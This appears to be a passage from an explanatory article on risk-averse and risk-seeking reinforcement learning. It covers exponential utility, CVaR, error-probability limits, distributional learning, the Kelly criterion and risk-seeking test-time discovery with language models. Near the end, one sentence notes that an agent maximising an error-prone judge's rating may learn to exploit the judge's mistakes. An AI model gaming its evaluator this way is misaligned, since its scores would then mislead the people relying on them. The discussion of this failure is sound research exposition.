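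The estimate settles where the weighted surprises balance. For an estimate *q* of the 9,000-dollar bet, this means

(1 − κ) × 0.999 × (10 − *q*) = (1 + κ) × 0.001 × (*q* + 9,000).

| κ | Value of the bet (dollars) | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | +6.99 | Accept |
| 0 | +0.99 | Accept |
| 0.05 | +0.04 | Accept |
| 0.1 | −1.01 | Decline |
| 0.5 | −16.98 | Decline |
| 0.9 | −158 | Decline |

As κ approaches 1, the value approaches the worst case. Unlike Q̂-learning, the algorithm can raise an estimate again after good results. Mihatsch and Neuneier proved that it converges under the usual conditions.

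Geibel and Wysotzki object that nobody can say explicitly how κ affects the value function. We can work out the effect for a single bet, as the table shows, but over many steps the agent applies κ each time to estimates that already reflect it. A designer who picks κ = 0.1 for a long task therefore can't easily tell how cautious the agent will be overall. The extra weight also doesn't depend on the size of the loss, so an agent with κ = 0.1 refuses the 9,000-dollar bet but also refuses to risk 9 dollars for 1 cent at the same odds.

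### Learning a certainty equivalent

Exponential utility avoids that last problem, but for a long time it was awkward to learn from samples. Su, Hau and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Total-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, found a simple update for tasks without discounting. The mean of a gamble is the number with the smallest average squared distance from the outcomes. The certainty equivalent under exponential utility similarly minimises the average of a different penalty, one that grows exponentially when an outcome falls below the number. An agent can approach it in small steps, using

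*q* ← *q* + η(1 − e^(−*z*/*T*)),

where *z* is the surprise and *T* is the risk tolerance.

In the 9,000-dollar bet, with *T* = 10,000 and an estimate of zero, a win of 10 dollars counts as 9.995 dollars and a loss of 9,000 dollars counts as 14,596. Their probability-weighted average is about −4.6 dollars, so the estimate falls until it reaches the certainty equivalent, also about −4.6. A loss of 9 dollars would count as only 9.004, so the agent is almost risk-neutral about small bets. *DROP* (2024) derives an update of the same shape, and reversing the sign of its parameter turns a pessimistic learner into an optimistic one.

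The exponential makes large surprises hard to handle. With the same *T*, a loss of 100,000 dollars counts as about 220 million, and a single update could ruin the estimate. Su and colleagues therefore set limits on the surprise. If a surprise falls outside them, the algorithm treats the agent as too risk-averse for the task to have a finite value. The algorithm can fail to find a good policy if the limits are too narrow, and is slow to detect excessive risk aversion if they are too wide.

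To optimise entropic value at risk (EVaR) instead, the algorithm learns estimates for several risk tolerances at once and picks the one with the best score. Su and colleagues tested this on a grid with a cliff. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.91 and in each of the other three directions with probability 0.03. Reaching the goal earns 2 points, and stepping into the cliff region loses the agent between 0.5 and 0.9 points and sends it back to a fixed square. They ran each learned policy for 48,000 episodes.

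| EVaR level | Mean return | Range of returns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (more cautious) | 1.92 | Above 0, up to 2 |
| 0.6 (less cautious) | −0.074 | Above −1, up to 2 |

The cautious policy fell off the cliff less often. But if these figures are right, the second policy cannot be the best one at level 0.6. EVaR is never higher than the mean, so the second policy scores at most −0.074, whereas the first policy scores above zero at any level because all its returns were positive. The reported standard deviation is 0.228 for both policies, so there may be a misprint. The evidence for convergence is better. At level 0.2, after about 20,000 samples, the learned values matched those from a planning method that was given the probabilities, both on the cliff and in a gambling task.

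The proofs and tests cover only problems small enough for the agent to store a separate estimate for every state and action. Su and colleagues say that one could combine the update with a neural network, but that extending the guarantees would be hard.

CVaR applied at each step is harder to learn in this way, because the CVaR of one sample is that sample. To estimate how bad the worst 10% of next states are, an agent needs several results from the same state and action, which it can get from a simulator but usually not in real life. Wang and Delage (2025), in *Planning and Learning in Average Risk-aware MDPs*, present an algorithm that uses repeated sampling to handle a wide range of risk measures in tasks that never end, such as maintenance or supply chains, and prove that it converges. They also propose an algorithm that needs no resampling, for a family of measures that includes the entropic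 one and the kind of balance point in the κ table. This second algorithm converged in their experiments, but they have not proved that it always does.

### A limit on the chance of an error

Geibel and Wysotzki kept danger out of the return. Their example is a chemical plant that may explode if the temperature or pressure gets too high. The return measures the plant's yield, and they think it inappropriate to include the harm from an explosion in the same number when human lives are at stake. A large negative reward would usually make the agent avoid explosions, but the designer wouldn't know how likely one still was.

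They define risk as the probability that a run ends in an *error state*. An agent can learn this probability much as it learns a return, by counting 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The designer sets a limit ω, and the agent tries to get the highest return it can while keeping its risk at or below ω. The probability covers everything the agent does from a given state onwards, so the limit applies to the total risk of all its remaining decisions rather than to each decision separately.

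The algorithm works with the weighted score

ξ × expected return − risk.

The algorithm starts with ξ = 0, so the agent first learns the safest policy it can. If even that policy is too dangerous, the designer finds out at this point. The algorithm then raises ξ step by step, giving the return more influence, until the risk in some state would exceed ω.

In a test, the agent moved around a grid of 36 squares with 11 error squares along two edges. One goal lay next to the error squares and the other in the far corner. Each move had a 21% chance of going in a wrong direction. Reaching a goal earned 1 point, the discount factor was 0.9, and ω was 0.13.

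- The safest policy kept the risk below 0.13 on all 25 other squares and had a mean value of 0.442.
- The policy with the highest return had a mean value of 0.46 but exceeded the limit on two squares.
- The algorithm stopped at ξ = 0.64, with a policy between the two that respected the limit everywhere.

Ignoring risk altogether would therefore have raised the agent's return by only about 4% over the safest policy. Geibel and Wysotzki also applied the algorithm to a tank that feeds a distillation column. The controller has to keep the outflow steady and the tank level and concentrations within their permitted ranges.

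When return and risk have the same discount factor, the weighted score leads to the same policies as an ordinary reward with a penalty of 1/ξ for each error, or about 1.56 points at ξ = 0.64. The algorithm in effect adjusts the penalty automatically until the agent behaves as the designer wants. Its advantage is that the designer states the acceptable probability of an error openly, so others can dispute it without knowing anything about rewards.

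The method is a heuristic and may miss the best policy. The best policy within a limit may choose at random between two actions, but Geibel and Wysotzki restrict the agent to fixed choices because these are more predictable. García and Fernández raise the more serious objection that the agent must make an error repeatedly to learn its probability. This is acceptable in a simulator but not with a real helicopter.

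Learning a cautious policy can still be dangerous, because most agents try random actions while they learn. If one action in 20 is random and one random action in 100 causes a crash, an agent that takes 2,000 actions has a 63% chance of crashing at least once. García and Fernández therefore treat safe exploration as a separate problem from the choice of criterion. For instance, a teacher can demonstrate safe behaviour before the agent starts, or the agent can ask for advice when it needs it. Another approach limits the agent to states from which it can probably return to its starting point.

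### Learning from the worst runs

Some learners adjust the policy directly instead of estimating the value of each action. A *policy gradient* method runs the current policy many times, then changes it so that the actions from the better runs become more likely. *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019) lists earlier methods of this kind that optimise CVaR.

CVaR is difficult to use because the agent learns only from its worst runs. At the 1% level, it uses 10 of every 1,000 runs and discards the rest. Suppose an agent takes the 9,000-dollar bet in batches of 100 runs. About 90% of the batches contain no loss, so their worst run is a 10-dollar win, which gives the agent no reason to stop betting. The other 10% put the CVaR at −9,000 dollars. The true CVaR is −891 dollars, and the agent must average its estimates over many batches to get close to it.

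An agent that learns only from its worst runs also misses its successes. If an agent in a maze fails in 95% of its runs and scores zero each time, the worst 10% of runs all score zero. The agent learns nothing from them, although some of the runs it discarded found the exit.

Applying CVaR at every step does not remove the difficulty. *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives guarantees for learning that criterion, but they depend on 1/α, which grows without limit as the CVaR level α approaches zero. The worst case therefore needs a different algorithm. A learner can find the worst case by remembering the lowest result so far, although it is the more extreme criterion, while CVaR requires the learner to estimate how often bad results occur.

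### Learning the whole distribution

An agent can learn the whole distribution of its returns instead of one score, then calculate whatever score it needs. A common method is to keep many estimates for each action, each for a different quantile. For the 10% quantile, the agent raises its estimate by 0.1η after every result above it and lowers it by 0.9η after every result below it. These changes balance on average when 10% of results fall below the estimate.

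This uses every run, including the good ones. The designer can also switch from the average to CVaR, or between CVaR levels, without changing what the agent records about a single gamble. In problems with many steps, the limits on dynamic programming that Marthe and others proved still apply, because the distribution the agent is learning depends on the actions it plans to take later.

Whether the learned distribution includes a rare loss depends on how many quantiles the agent keeps. Suppose it keeps 100 quantiles of the 9,000-dollar bet, at 0.5%, 1.5%, 2.5% and so on. The loss has a probability of only 0.1%, so even the lowest quantile settles near +10. The learned distribution then omits the loss, and its average is 10 dollars instead of 99 cents. With 1,000 quantiles, the lowest is at 0.05% and settles near −9,000, and the average is correct. An agent that learns a distribution may therefore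 estimate this bet's value less accurately than one that learns only the mean.

García and Fernández wrote in 2015 that one algorithm combining a learned distribution with CVaR had proved effective only in a very simple problem with 14 states.

### Rewards that compound

A designer can make an agent maximise growth without changing the learning algorithm. If the reward at each step is the change in the logarithm of the agent's wealth, the rewards add up to the logarithm of its final wealth minus that of its starting wealth. An ordinary learner that maximises the average of these rewards then follows the Kelly criterion. With the 60% coin, it should learn to stake 20% of its wealth, whereas it would learn to stake everything if the reward were in dollars.

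Learning either policy from experience takes many games. An agent that plays 100 games of ten tosses and stakes everything on every toss has a 55% chance of being ruined in all 100, so it may give up the policy even though it maximises the average.

The growth-seeking agent has difficulty distinguishing a stake of 10% from one of 20%. Typical growth per toss differs by only about half a percentage point, while the difference on any one toss varies by about 10 percentage points through luck. Even if the agent sees what both stakes would have paid on the same toss, it needs roughly 1,550 tosses before the average difference is twice its standard error. An agent that estimates the chance of heads and calculates the stake from it uses its data much more efficiently.

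The logarithm also needs a lower limit. An agent that stakes everything and loses receives a reward of minus infinity, which makes its average reward minus infinity too. The designer can treat bankruptcy as having one cent left, but the penalty depends on the amount chosen, and a tenth of a cent would increase it by about 2.3.

### When only the best attempt counts

Risk-seeking is right for some tasks. For Koenig and Simmons's racing robot, only first place counts. Suppose it has to finish in under 10 minutes to win. One route always takes 11 minutes. The other takes 9 minutes with probability 0.3 and 30 minutes otherwise, for an average of 23.7. A robot that minimises its average time takes the first route, so it never wins.

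The same reasoning applies to a search for one excellent solution. Suppose one program always produces designs that score 0.8. Another produces designs that score 0.1 in 99% of cases and 1.0 in the other 1%, for an average of 0.109. If an engineer generates 512 designs and keeps the best, the second program has a 99.4% chance of producing one that scores 1.0.

Training a language model to solve problems in several attempts raises a similar question. The usual measure is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. For a single problem marked right or wrong, this rises with *p*, so the policy with the best average also has the best pass@k. With several problems, the two measures can rank models differently. Given two problems, a model that solves the first in half its attempts and never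 solves the second has an average success rate of 25% and a pass@10 of 50%. A model that solves each problem in 20% of its attempts has a lower average, 20%, but a pass@10 of 89%.

In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on one scientific or engineering problem at a time to beat the best known solution. They argue that ordinary reinforcement learning has the wrong objective for this task. A model that maximises its average score may settle for safe answers, but it only needs to beat the record once, even if its average score is very low.

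Their training objective is based on the average of e^(β*R*), where *R* is the score of an attempt and β is a positive number. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026), which builds on the method, writes the objective for a given starting point as

(1/β) ln E[e^(β*R*)].

This is the certainty equivalent under exponential utility with *T* = −1/β, so the sign of the risk tolerance is reversed. As β approaches zero it becomes the average score, and as β grows it approaches the maximum. In the two-program example, the erratic program scores higher when β is above about 23.

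Yuksekgonul and colleagues found it hard to choose a single β. Training becomes unstable if β is too large early on, and the best attempts hardly stand out if it is too small later, when improvements are tiny. They therefore adjust β for each group of 64 attempts so that the weights are always as concentrated as if the model learned equally from the better half of the group and ignored the rest. If 63 attempts tie and one is better, the better one gets about 31% of the total weight instead of an equal share of 1.6%, however small its lead.

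The method also stores earlier solutions and uses promising ones as starting points. It scores each solution by the best result it has led to, not the average, and adds a bonus for those it has rarely tried. Each run uses an open model, gpt-oss-120b, for 50 rounds of 512 attempts and costs about 500 dollars.

| Task | Best human result | Best previous AI result | New result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős minimum overlap problem (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380876 |
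| Program for an A100 graphics chip (microseconds) | 4,531 | – | 2,198 |
| Program for an H100 graphics chip (microseconds) | 1,371 | – | 1,161 |
| AtCoder programming contest (higher is better) | 566,997 | 558,026 | 567,062 |
| Removing noise from single-cell data (higher is better) | 0.64 | – | 0.71 |

The gains vary widely. The program for the A100 chip takes less than half as long as the best human one, while the contest result is higher by about 0.01%. Because the method combines continued training, stored solutions and the risk-seeking objective, the results support the method as a whole but don't show how much the objective contributed.

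Aiming at the maximum can also make a search too narrow. *CURIO* (2026) warns that a larger β may reduce exploration of directions that score badly now but could lead to better results later. An agent can therefore be strongly risk-seeking about scores and still keep trying the same few ideas. To counter this, the paper adds a bonus for attempts whose effects are hard to predict.

### Who bears the failures

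Risk-seeking suits this kind of search because failures do little harm. If 25,599 attempts produce slow or broken programs and one sets a record, the researchers keep that one and delete the rest. Yuksekgonul and colleagues point out that ordinary reinforcement learning is for policies that people will use repeatedly, and that discovery involves no such repeated use. An agent that trades with real money can't undo its bad trades. If it were trained for its best result, it might learn to make one very profitable trade and 511 ruinous ones.

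A search for the highest score also depends on accurate scores. If all 25,600 attempts were equally good and the scores had independent, normally distributed errors, the winner's score would be too high by about four standard deviations on average. This is the optimizer's curse again, with far more options than before. The curse matters little for the mathematical problems, where the solution proves the bound, and experts or contest organisers reviewed the results. But an agent that seeks the highest rating from an error-prone judge may learn to find the judge's mistakes instead of better solutions.

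García and Fernández object that building in caution by transforming an agent's values can make the agent too pessimistic, and that the transformed values no longer show what its actions are worth in the long run. The second objection applies to Mihatsch and Neuneier's method, which stores only the weighted estimate. It applies much less to Geibel and Wysotzki's algorithm, which stores the expected return and the risk separately, so an engineer can inspect both.

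How cautious an agent should be also depends on how many copies of it are running. A company running 10,000 copies of a policy, each taking the 9,000-dollar bet, is in much the same position as the insurer with many boats. The copies have the same flaws, so one flaw can make them all lose at once, as a storm might sink every boat. One copy's bet doesn't show whether the losses are independent.
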